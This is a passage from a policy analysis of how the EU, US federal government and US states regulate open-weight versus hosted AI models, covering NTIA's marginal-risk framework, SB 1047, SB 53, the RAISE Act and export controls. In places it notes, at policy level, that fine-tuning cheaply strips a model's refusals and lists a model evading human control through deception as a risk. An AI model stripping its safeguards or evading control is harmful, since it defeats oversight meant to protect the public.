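The Act sets the same requirements for hosted and open-weight models that pose systemic risk. Article 55 contains no rule specific to either mode of release, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the additional obligations extend to open-source models. For models outside that class, the Act is more lenient toward open release. These articles therefore don't support the claim that the Act is stricter on open weights.

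That impression may come from how much an open-source developer loses at the threshold. In the table, a non-EU publisher goes from two duties to ten when its model enters the systemic-risk class, while a non-EU host goes from five to ten. In the earlier calculation, 20 billion extra parameters were enough to move a model into that class.

Ordinary adversarial testing costs about the same whether the developer plans to host the model or publish its weights. Article 55 does not mention an adversarial fine-tuning test, but a regulator could argue that state-of-the-art evaluation of open weights includes one, which would make open release more expensive.

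A host can report incidents more easily than a publisher of open weights because it has usage logs. Both must also report possible corrective measures, but a publisher has few available.

The security duty is heavier for hosts than for publishers, because a host has to protect its weights for as long as it runs the model, while a publisher has no reason to guard them against theft after release. Recital 115 lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the dangers, and securing the weights among the possible protections.

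Article 55's duty to mitigate risks could prevent a developer from publishing a model's weights, because the developer can't restrict access to them after release. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* describes restricting access as a typical mitigation for the risk that a model's release will help people develop biological weapons. If only restricted access would be adequate for a model, Article 55 would in effect forbid publishing its weights but allow a restricted hosted service.

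*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* criticises the EU's rules as comprehensive for closed systems but missing some of the risks of open weights. It also warns that duties to monitor and control a model are more burdensome for developers who can't see what users do with it. Both criticisms can be correct, because the Act's duties of control suit a provider that still controls its model. Article 55 does not settle whether the Commission should enforce these duties literally against developers who publish weights or excuse them from what they can't do. It leaves much to the Commission's guidelines and a voluntary Code of Practice.

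## The United States, 2023–2024: the NTIA report and the test of marginal risk

In late 2023, while EU negotiators argued over which models the AI Act should regulate, the US government began to study whether to restrict open weights at all. In July 2024, it concluded that it did not have enough evidence to restrict them. The conclusion was based on marginal risk, the m in the irreversibility argument, and it left the burden of proof with the government rather than developers.

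### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a model with a wide range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

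A model also meets the definition if people could easily modify it to perform that well. Safeguards added by the developer don't exempt it. An adversarial fine-tuning test works on the same principle. The definition therefore covers a hosted model based on what it could do without its safeguards, even though its users never get the weights.

The order told the Commerce Department to require companies developing such models to report their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team (adversarial) tests. Until the department set other criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The general threshold was ten times the EU's. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26 operations.

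This duty applied to both hosted and open-weight models. It began when a company developed a model or showed an intent to, which could be long before the company chose between hosting the model and publishing it. But the order required companies only to report results. A company could have reported that its model helped novices with biological weapons and published the weights the next day without violating the reporting duty. The order also told the standards agency NIST to write testing guidelines, and that work led to NIST's guidance on misuse risk. Until the guidelines existed, a company had to report the results of any relevant tests it had run, but this part of the order did not require it to run any.

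Section 4.6 dealt with open weights separately. It cited substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and send the President a report with policy recommendations. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote the report.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, contains some similar tasks.

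### The marginal-risk framework

In February 2024, the month NTIA asked for public comments, 25 researchers proposed a method for judging the risks of open models. Their paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. NTIA later quoted this definition. Most of the researchers came from universities, but the group also included people from Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or distribute open models.

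The framework has six steps. The table follows the paper's analysis in applying them to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

| Step | Question | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Anyone from a lone hacker to a state could use it to find flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How serious is the threat without open models? | Attackers already have free tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw that works |
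| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Defenders run the same tools, protect systems in layers and pay outsiders to report flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | What evidence shows that open models make it worse? | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model |
| 5. Ease of defence | Could society adapt to the added risk? | Yes, partly by using AI to test software and detect attacks |
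| 6. Uncertainty | What does the analysis assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models don't greatly favour attackers |

The comparison with closed models also matters at step 4. The researchers gave the same flawed code to ChatGPT, a hosted service, and to Llama 2, an open-weight model, and both found the flaw. A host can monitor such requests, but it can't easily tell an attacker from a programmer checking their own code. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was low.

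That conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions at step 6, and it is now out of date. By 2026, UK AISI was testing models on whole simulated attacks. Anyone applying the framework to a current model would need new evidence for most of the steps.

The same method can also show a high marginal risk. People made fake sexual images of others with Photoshop long before open image models existed, but Kapoor and colleagues found that open models made this much easier for non-experts. Users can fine-tune them to depict a specific person, get round their guardrails and run many of them on a laptop. The images had already harmed people, and the researchers thought it would be difficult to defend against them. They thought it infeasible to stop the general models from spreading, but said authorities could crack down on versions built for this purpose and on distribution of the images.

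The researchers also scored seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Four offered no evidence of marginal risk at all:

- A study of biological weapons did not compare the model's help with information already on the internet. It also overlooked existing controls on buying the raw materials.
- A study of disinformation showed that models make false content cheaper to write. It left out the cost of distributing that content, which is probably larger.
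- A study of cyberattacks gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident by helping to create malware.
- A study of personalised scam emails did not examine whether open models could get past the protections in email services and operating systems.

Kapoor and colleagues claimed only that these studies did not demonstrate an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong. This is a weaker claim than saying that the risk is low. If nobody has compared a model with a search engine, the comparison could show that the model adds risk or that it doesn't.

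The framework alone is not enough to determine whether a developer should publish a model. The researchers acknowledge that it does not include a comparison of risks and benefits or cover unforeseen dangers. They recommended that governments fund research on marginal risk and consider further intervention if the research showed that this risk was significant. NTIA took much the same position five months later.

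### How NTIA assessed open weights

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) drew on 332 public comments, two public events, other meetings with experts and the existing literature. The commenters disagreed about whether to restrict open weights. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) argued that restriction would slow innovation without reducing the risks. The Center for AI Policy, in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), asked the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The think tank CNAS (2024) stressed that publication is irreversible and that safeguards are easy to remove.

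NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater with open weights than with closed models of the same class.
2. It is greater with dual-use foundation models than with other technologies, including search engines and smaller AI models.
3. It goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public. NTIA considered this condition most relevant to policies that would restrict publication.

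Suppose a new open-weight model can help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. The risk fails the first condition if hosted models give the same help just as readily, the second if a search engine does, and the third if people can already download an equally helpful model. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another one. NTIA also applied the same conditions to benefits.

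NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than information already on the internet. It expected that future models might do so, especially if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected data. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. On cyberattacks, it judged the marginal risk unclear and thought phishing and other forms of deception might be the most significant near-term danger.

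The evidence of actual harm was clearest for sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. But the image models used to make them had well under 10 billion parameters, so a restriction based on the order's definition would not have covered them. Parameter counts were also becoming a worse guide to ability. NTIA noted that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

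### Three options

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter compares three options: restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

Restriction could mean export controls, licensing, compulsory staged release, or a ban on publishing certain weights. It might keep dangerous models from terrorists and rival states. But NTIA expected it to hinder outside scrutiny and safety research, and to push investment and talent abroad. If other countries allowed publication, the risks would remain. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech.

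NTIA also saw drawbacks in promoting openness without monitoring, which would limit the government's ability to understand the risks and could make them worse. Monitoring would cost public money and burden companies, particularly small ones, but it would give officials time to hire experts and develop ways to respond to specific dangers. NTIA chose monitoring and advised against restricting open weights "at this time", while keeping restriction as a future option.

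One of NTIA's reasons against a ban was that it would cut off evidence, because researchers learn about open models by using them. This is a good argument for giving researchers access to the weights, but a weaker one for giving it to everybody. NTIA also mentioned structured access, under which a developer can let approved researchers work with a model without publishing it.

### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

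NTIA's *Recommendations* describes the monitoring as a cycle. The government would first collect evidence through audits, research and tests. For each risk, it would keep a list of indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses. It would then compare the evidence with the thresholds and, if necessary, act.

An important measure for NTIA is the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Closed models would give early warning of capabilities that open-weight models might later have. NTIA therefore recommended that the government encourage, and where appropriate require, independent or government audits of certain closed models, especially those ahead of the best open ones. Some hosted models would face more scrutiny so that the government had evidence about future open releases.

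An appendix to the report shows how officials might decide what to do about the risk that AI helps someone in the United States make a weapon. Evaluators would ask how much education a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and how easily that person can get the materials. The table shows which responses officials should consider. "Models" means restricting particular classes of model, including both the release of open weights and access to closed models. "Materials" means restricting physical supplies, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning APIs for closed models.

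| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
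| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

If a model enabled someone with a master's degree to make a weapon from unregulated specialist supplies, officials would consider restricting either that class of model or the supplies. NTIA meant the grid only as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists. Even so, under the grid, dangerous capabilities would not automatically lead to limits on open weights. Officials might control the supplies instead, and any restrictions on models would also apply to hosted ones.

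NTIA's general standard for intervention was that the marginal risks should "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. It added that limits on access to models should require "significant evidence of risk", but did not say how much evidence would be significant or how far the risks had to outweigh the benefits.

### The burden of proof

Under this standard, a developer may publish unless the government can show that the added risk is too high. The opposite rule would require the developer to show that the added risk is acceptable before publishing. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is good, but they can lead to opposite decisions when it is poor.

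In the invented example from the earlier irreversibility argument, publishing a model is worthwhile if the chance that it has a dangerous capability that testing missed is below about 0.28%. Suppose the available tests show only that this chance is between 0.1% and 2%. If the developer has to prove that the chance is below 0.28%, it can't, and the weights stay private. If the government instead has to prove that the expected loss is at least three times the benefit, which is one reading of "substantially outweigh", it has to show that the chance is above 0.83%. It can't do that either, so the developer may publish.

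Irreversibility is a reason to put the burden on the developer in such a case, because a developer that wrongly withholds weights can still publish them later. NTIA accepted that publication is practically irreversible, yet its standard would allow publication even when the expected loss is somewhat larger than the benefit.

One reason to accept that standard is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model is safe in every possible use, so strictly requiring such proof could amount to a ban. The harm from a ban is also easy to overlook, because nobody sees the research and products it prevents. In 2024, NTIA had also found no model that gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet did, which made the danger of waiting for better evidence seem small.

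Anthony Barrett, one of the commenters NTIA cited, proposed a less demanding rule called staged release. Developers would publish the weights only after a period of restricted access without substantial harm, and only once they were sufficiently confident in their management of the risks. This would require more evidence before open release than before hosting, but not proof of complete safety. NTIA discussed compulsory staged release as a form of restriction, so it rejected the option along with other restrictions for the time being.

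NTIA recommended that the government set criteria for which dual-use models should undergo testing before their weights become widely available, and that the results be public where possible. If the government had made such tests compulsory, some open releases would have needed evidence in advance. But NTIA did not propose a result that models had to achieve, so a poor result would not by itself have stopped publication, though it would have given officials a reason to consider acting.

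The greatest difficulty for NTIA's approach is that the evidence may come too late. Most research examines models that developers have already released, and NTIA itself warned that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence that would justify restricting weights "might arise only after" models with the dangerous capabilities were out. A restriction would then do little about any weights already public.

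The runway was meant to solve this problem by letting officials study closed models first, but it works only if closed models gain each dangerous capability first and the government can act before open ones catch up. Nine months passed between the executive order and the report, which only made recommendations. In 2026, UK AISI estimated a shorter gap between closed and open models in cyber capability, four to seven months, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the gap was closing. The gap may be wider for newer models, but a government would still need its tests, thresholds and legal powers ready in advance. American restrictions also would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights. NTIA recognised that the effect of restrictions would depend heavily on cooperation between countries.

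### Reactions to the report

Supporters of open models mostly welcomed the report. In the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), policy director Prem Trivedi praised the report for recognizing that open models benefit public safety, competition and research. An article in Tech Policy Press defended the approach as more than "wait and see", since NTIA also wanted investment in staff and infrastructure for monitoring. *Doomsday Isn’t Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, published in the newsletter From the New World, called the weighing of marginal risks and benefits realistic but argued that the benefits were far greater than this even-handed treatment implied.

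Alan Davidson, who headed NTIA, told the Associated Press that there had been a strong narrative about long-term risks a year earlier, and that the report took "a more balanced view". *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (O'Brien, 2024), the article that quoted him, also noted that JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, strongly supported open-source AI. Leading figures in both parties were therefore reluctant to restrict it.

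In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) criticised the NTIA consultation. NTIA had asked about 52 questions, and most respondents answered only one or two. Most of those who gave their names had a direct stake in the issue, and very few consumers took part. Respondents mostly seemed to favour open-source AI but had concerns about its risks. By contrast, in a 2023 poll of 1,128 people that Aaronson cites, 47% opposed "open sourcing powerful AI models" and 23% supported it.

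The final report's endnotes cite and quote many comments, so Aaronson's further complaint that it gave no details of the public response goes too far. But NTIA did not answer every comment it quoted. It quoted Barrett's proposed conditions for publishing weights without explaining why it did not recommend them.

### What became of the monitoring

NTIA's plan depended on capacity that the government did not have. NTIA said so and made building that capacity a significant part of its recommendations. Less than six months after the report came out, Trump revoked the order that had commissioned it and imposed the reporting duty for large models. The report had no legal force of its own, so no agency had to carry out the plan.

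The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, already does part of the monitoring by testing prominent open-weight models and comparing them with the frontier. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that month, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model when it was released but still behind leading American ones. In April 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

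The eight-month estimate is close to the runway measure that NTIA wanted. However, CAISI made all three assessments after the weights were public. The assessments can help officials anticipate later models and prepare defences, but they can't inform the decision whether to release the models tested. As for the rest of the cycle, there appear to be no public risk thresholds with planned responses, and no general federal criteria for deciding which models need testing before their developers publish the weights.

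## California and New York, 2024–2026: duties triggered by making a model available

While NTIA was deciding not to restrict open weights, California's legislature was debating a bill that would have forbidden developers to release models that posed too great a risk. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but let them decide whether to release a model. The release duties in the bill and these laws apply whether a developer offers a model as a service or as a download.

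### What SB 1047 required before release

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (the general threshold in Executive Order 14110) at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which includes mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

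Before training a covered model, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol with a testing procedure. The protocol would have had to explain how the tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which the bill defines to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. This requirement comes close to requiring an adversarial fine-tuning test, and it would have applied to hosted models as well as open ones.

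Before releasing the model for public or commercial use, the developer would have had to:

- assess whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable critical harm;
- record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them;
- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place;
- take reasonable care, as far as possible, that people could trace any critical harm back to the model.

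If there was still an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill forbade release.

The wording is the same for hosted deployment and open-weight release, but open release would have needed stronger evidence to pass. Developers could take safeguards into account "as appropriate" when testing a model. A host could therefore count its filters and account checks, but a publisher of open weights could count only safeguards that keep working on other people's machines.

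The standard of proof loosened as the bill moved through the legislature. Earlier drafts exempted a model from some duties if its developer could show that the model had no hazardous capability, even allowing for later modifications. A marked-up draft from mid-2024 on the legislation-tracking site LegiPlex shows lawmakers replacing "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then proposed dropping the exemption. The final bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk. A publisher of open weights could have shown that it took reasonable care, even though it could hardly have excluded every dangerous modification.

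### Copies outside the developer's control

SB 1047 also required developers to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" in place before they began training. Developers cannot shut down copies of weights they have published, so the final definition covered only training, models "controlled by a developer" and derivatives the developer controls. The bill counted unmodified copies as derivatives, so the shutdown duty did not apply to copies that other people had downloaded and the developer no longer controlled.

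The bill limits other continuing duties in the same way. The developer would have had to protect derivatives against unauthorised access, and report safety incidents affecting them, only if it controlled them. But the duty to provide safeguards before release and the ban on unreasonable risk have no such limit. This fits the irreversibility argument well, because the developer would have had to consider, before publishing the weights, what strangers might do with their copies, and would have had few duties towards those copies afterwards.

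The one indirect way to shut down a downloaded copy was through companies that rent out large computing clusters. They would have been required to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, even if the customer was only running one.

Responsibility for a fine-tuned version depended on how much computation and money the fine-tuning took. A company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. Otherwise, only the original developer would have had those duties, including when someone else spent tens of dollars on removing the model's refusals.

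Read literally, the definition of a derivative covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million, which excludes the cheap modifications that worry people most. This looks like a drafting mistake. The original developer would still have had to test for such modifications, because the testing duty covers fine-tuning regardless of cost. A court could also have found that the original model materially enabled the harm.

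### The open-source objection and the veto

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that California's SB 1047 would stifle open-source development. She thought programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to shut down. She also objected to holding the original developer responsible for what others did with the model.

Wiener responded to such criticism by saying that the shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, and that responsibility passed to anyone who substantially changed a model. He also pointed out that the $100 million threshold spared start-ups and academics.

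The bill's final text supports Wiener's answer on shutdown, but his answer on responsibility is weaker because misuse rarely requires $10 million of fine-tuning. Still, the bill would not have made a developer liable for every crime committed with its model. A developer that had tested for dangerous modifications and taken reasonable precautions would have had a good defence even if harm occurred.

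Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*, he considered it too stringent and one-size-fits-all. His veto message objected to choosing models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not take into account whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. The message did not mention open-source models, so the veto is weak evidence of how California would have settled that dispute.

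### SB 53 and the meaning of "deploy"

Newsom asked a group of researchers for an alternative, and their 2025 report emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener then built the report's findings into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. Hosting a model counts as deployment because it lets people use the model, and so does publishing the weights, which also lets people modify and copy it. Giving outside evaluators access to a model does not count as deployment.

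A frontier model is again one trained with more than 10^26 operations, this time with no minimum cost. Before or at the moment of deploying a new one, its developer must publish a transparency report. What goes into the report depends on the developer's size:

| Content of the transparency report | Any frontier developer | Annual revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Website, contact mechanism and release date | Yes | Yes |
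| Languages and types of output | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses and restrictions on use | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | No | Yes |
| Other steps taken under the developer's safety framework | No | Yes |

A laboratory with revenue of $300 million could therefore publish a frontier model's weights with a page on its languages and intended uses, but no safety results. Even if the laboratory left out that page, it would not face a fine under the clause on fines, which covers only large developers. The revenue test is formally the same for open-weight release and hosted deployment, but it may favour laboratories that give their models away and earn little from them.

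Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must describe how they set capability thresholds, use outside assessors, and review their assessments when deciding whether to deploy. The state does not prescribe any particular test or passing result. But if a developer commits in its framework to an adversarial fine-tuning test before open release, it can be fined up to $1 million for skipping the test. The state can therefore use SB 53 to enforce a stricter rule for open weights if a developer has adopted one. The developer may change the rule if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

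Only one duty in SB 53 clearly differs by deployment mode, and it is lighter for open weights. A developer's framework must cover security for "unreleased model weights". For a given model, this duty ends when the developer publishes the weights, but it continues for as long as a developer that hosts the model keeps them private.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs a downloaded model seems to fall outside this definition. SB 1047 would have covered an attack on critical infrastructure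 if the model gave precise instructions for it.

Both texts also include a form of marginal-risk test, which excludes harm from information that people can already find elsewhere. Under SB 53, the information must be available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer in California can't dismiss its model's advice on biological weapons on the grounds that an earlier open-weight model gives the same advice. NTIA, by contrast, compared new releases with the weights already public. At least for information, SB 53's rule prevents each release from raising the baseline for the next.

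Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) compared SB 53 unfavourably with the RAISE Act, a New York bill that would have barred companies from releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. Within months, New York had dropped that prohibition too.

### The RAISE Act before and after amendment

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Before deployment, they had to publish a safety protocol, keep records of their tests and put safeguards in place. Their testing procedure had to cover whether people could misuse or modify the model in ways that increased the risk of critical harm.

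A large developer also could not deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The words "doing so" make the test depend on the particular act of deployment, so a model that creates an acceptable risk behind a host's filters might create an unreasonable one as a download.

The Act also limited the developer's responsibility when another person intervened to cause the harm. The developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable, probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols. If a publisher had argued that it could do nothing once the weights were out, a regulator could have replied that it should have kept them private.

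Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, only after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. The compromise took much of its wording from California's law. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

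The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original provisions and replaces them:

| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release with unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban |
| Safeguards | Developer must implement appropriate ones | Developer must follow its own framework |
| Test evidence | Detailed records of tests and results | Public summaries of assessments and results |
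| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered if computing costs exceed $5 million | No separate rule |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Court order to stop a violation | Available to the attorney general | Not provided for |

A distilled model is a smaller one that a developer trains on a larger model's output to give it similar abilities. The old rule could have covered an open-weight model that was cheap to train but nearly as capable as the frontier model it was distilled from. The new text covers such a model only if its training takes more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that applies to any other model.

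The amendment broadened the description of risk but weakened the developer's duty. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that it removed the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" conditions, so a risk now counts if the model would contribute materially to the harm. A developer that finds such a risk must report it, but may then release the model unless its own framework forbids release.

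One ban on deployment remains in New York, where a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement that lists its owners, addresses and contacts. This registration requirement provides no evidence about the model's safety. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by mid-November. The state's financial regulator, which runs the registration, can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could later require more detailed evidence without a new statute.

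A company that offers someone else's open-weight model as a service generally has no duties under New York's amended Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. New York leaves the duties with the laboratory that trained the model, whereas China puts them on the company that opens the service.

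### Illinois and the prospect of a federal override

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses almost the same definition of "deploy" as California's law and requires the same kind of transparency report. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to have a framework and an independent audit follow a year later.

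Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the only state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in it and provide access to unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but doesn't have to test the model. Because the audit is annual, a company can publish weights in March and not have that decision audited until December. If the audit finds a problem, the company could still restrict access to a hosted model, but with published weights it could only apply the findings to its next release.

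In October 2026, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* named California, New York and Illinois as the states with frontier-model laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks.

The federal government has opposed these state efforts. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* describes an order in which President Trump criticised the patchwork of state rules. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law pre-empting it, although some pending bills would.

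### One model under each law

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion spends $150 million to train a model, using 2 × 10^26 operations. In the hosted version, filters block nearly all requests for help with weapons. When evaluators remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, it gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, beyond what public sources provide. The table assumes that each law is fully in force and that the company's own framework doesn't forbid either release.

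| Law | Required before either release | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Protocol, risk assessment, test records, safeguards | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |
| RAISE as passed | Published protocol, test records, safeguards | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |
| SB 53 | Published framework; report with risk summaries | Allowed | Allowed |
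| RAISE as amended | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement | Allowed | Allowed |
| Illinois | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement; annual audit | Allowed | Allowed |

This conclusion is only probable because neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act defines an unreasonable risk. The company could argue that few people have the materials and skill to use the model's advice.

Under the three enacted laws, the company must disclose the danger in its summaries, though it may redact details to protect public safety. It can publish the weights at the same time as the report, so officials may have no time to react. If it breaks its own framework in doing so, California can fine it up to $1 million, less than 1% of the $150 million it spent on training. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the computing cost for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety,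 which would be up to $15 million if the whole $150 million went to computing.

The laws also differ if the company hosts the model in January and publishes the weights in June. The bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have applied again in June, because publication is another way of making the model available. SB 53 requires a report only for a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The weights have not changed since January, so the company could argue that its January report is enough, even if that report considered only the hosted service.

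## Export controls, 2025–2026: why published weights fall outside

The state laws in force let a developer release almost any model once it has published its report. The federal government can go further by requiring a licence before a company sends technology abroad. In June 2026 it used this power against two models hosted by the American company Anthropic, and Anthropic shut them down worldwide within hours. The government could not have done the same to a model already available for download, because US export law generally does not cover published technology.

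### How publication takes technology out of export law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. An export can happen without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an engineer who is a foreign citizen without US permanent residence, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a "deemed export".

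*§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR excludes unclassified technology or software from the export regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website is enough. The section does not mention AI, but weights that anyone may download and share easily fit the description.

If the licence forbids people to redistribute the weights, the model may not count as published, even though anyone can download it. A ban on commercial use is less of a problem because it restricts use rather than sharing. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a model can lose its open-source exemption if its licence restricts use.

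The section has two exceptions. Some published encryption software remains under export control unless its source code meets further conditions. Files posted online that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun also remain controlled. The government could presumably add a third exception for dangerous weights, but only by changing the regulations.

China's draft export catalogue starts from the opposite position and counts publishing a restricted model's weights as an export.

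### The AI Diffusion rule

BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created a control category, 4E091, for model weights. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the category covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047. A companion rule extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States.

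The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the new controls as necessary for national security and foreign policy, and as intended to reduce the risks from "unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models". The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the rule restricted transfers of closed weights to "non-trusted actors" and set security standards for protecting them. It also states that the rule did not inhibit the publication of open weights "in any way".

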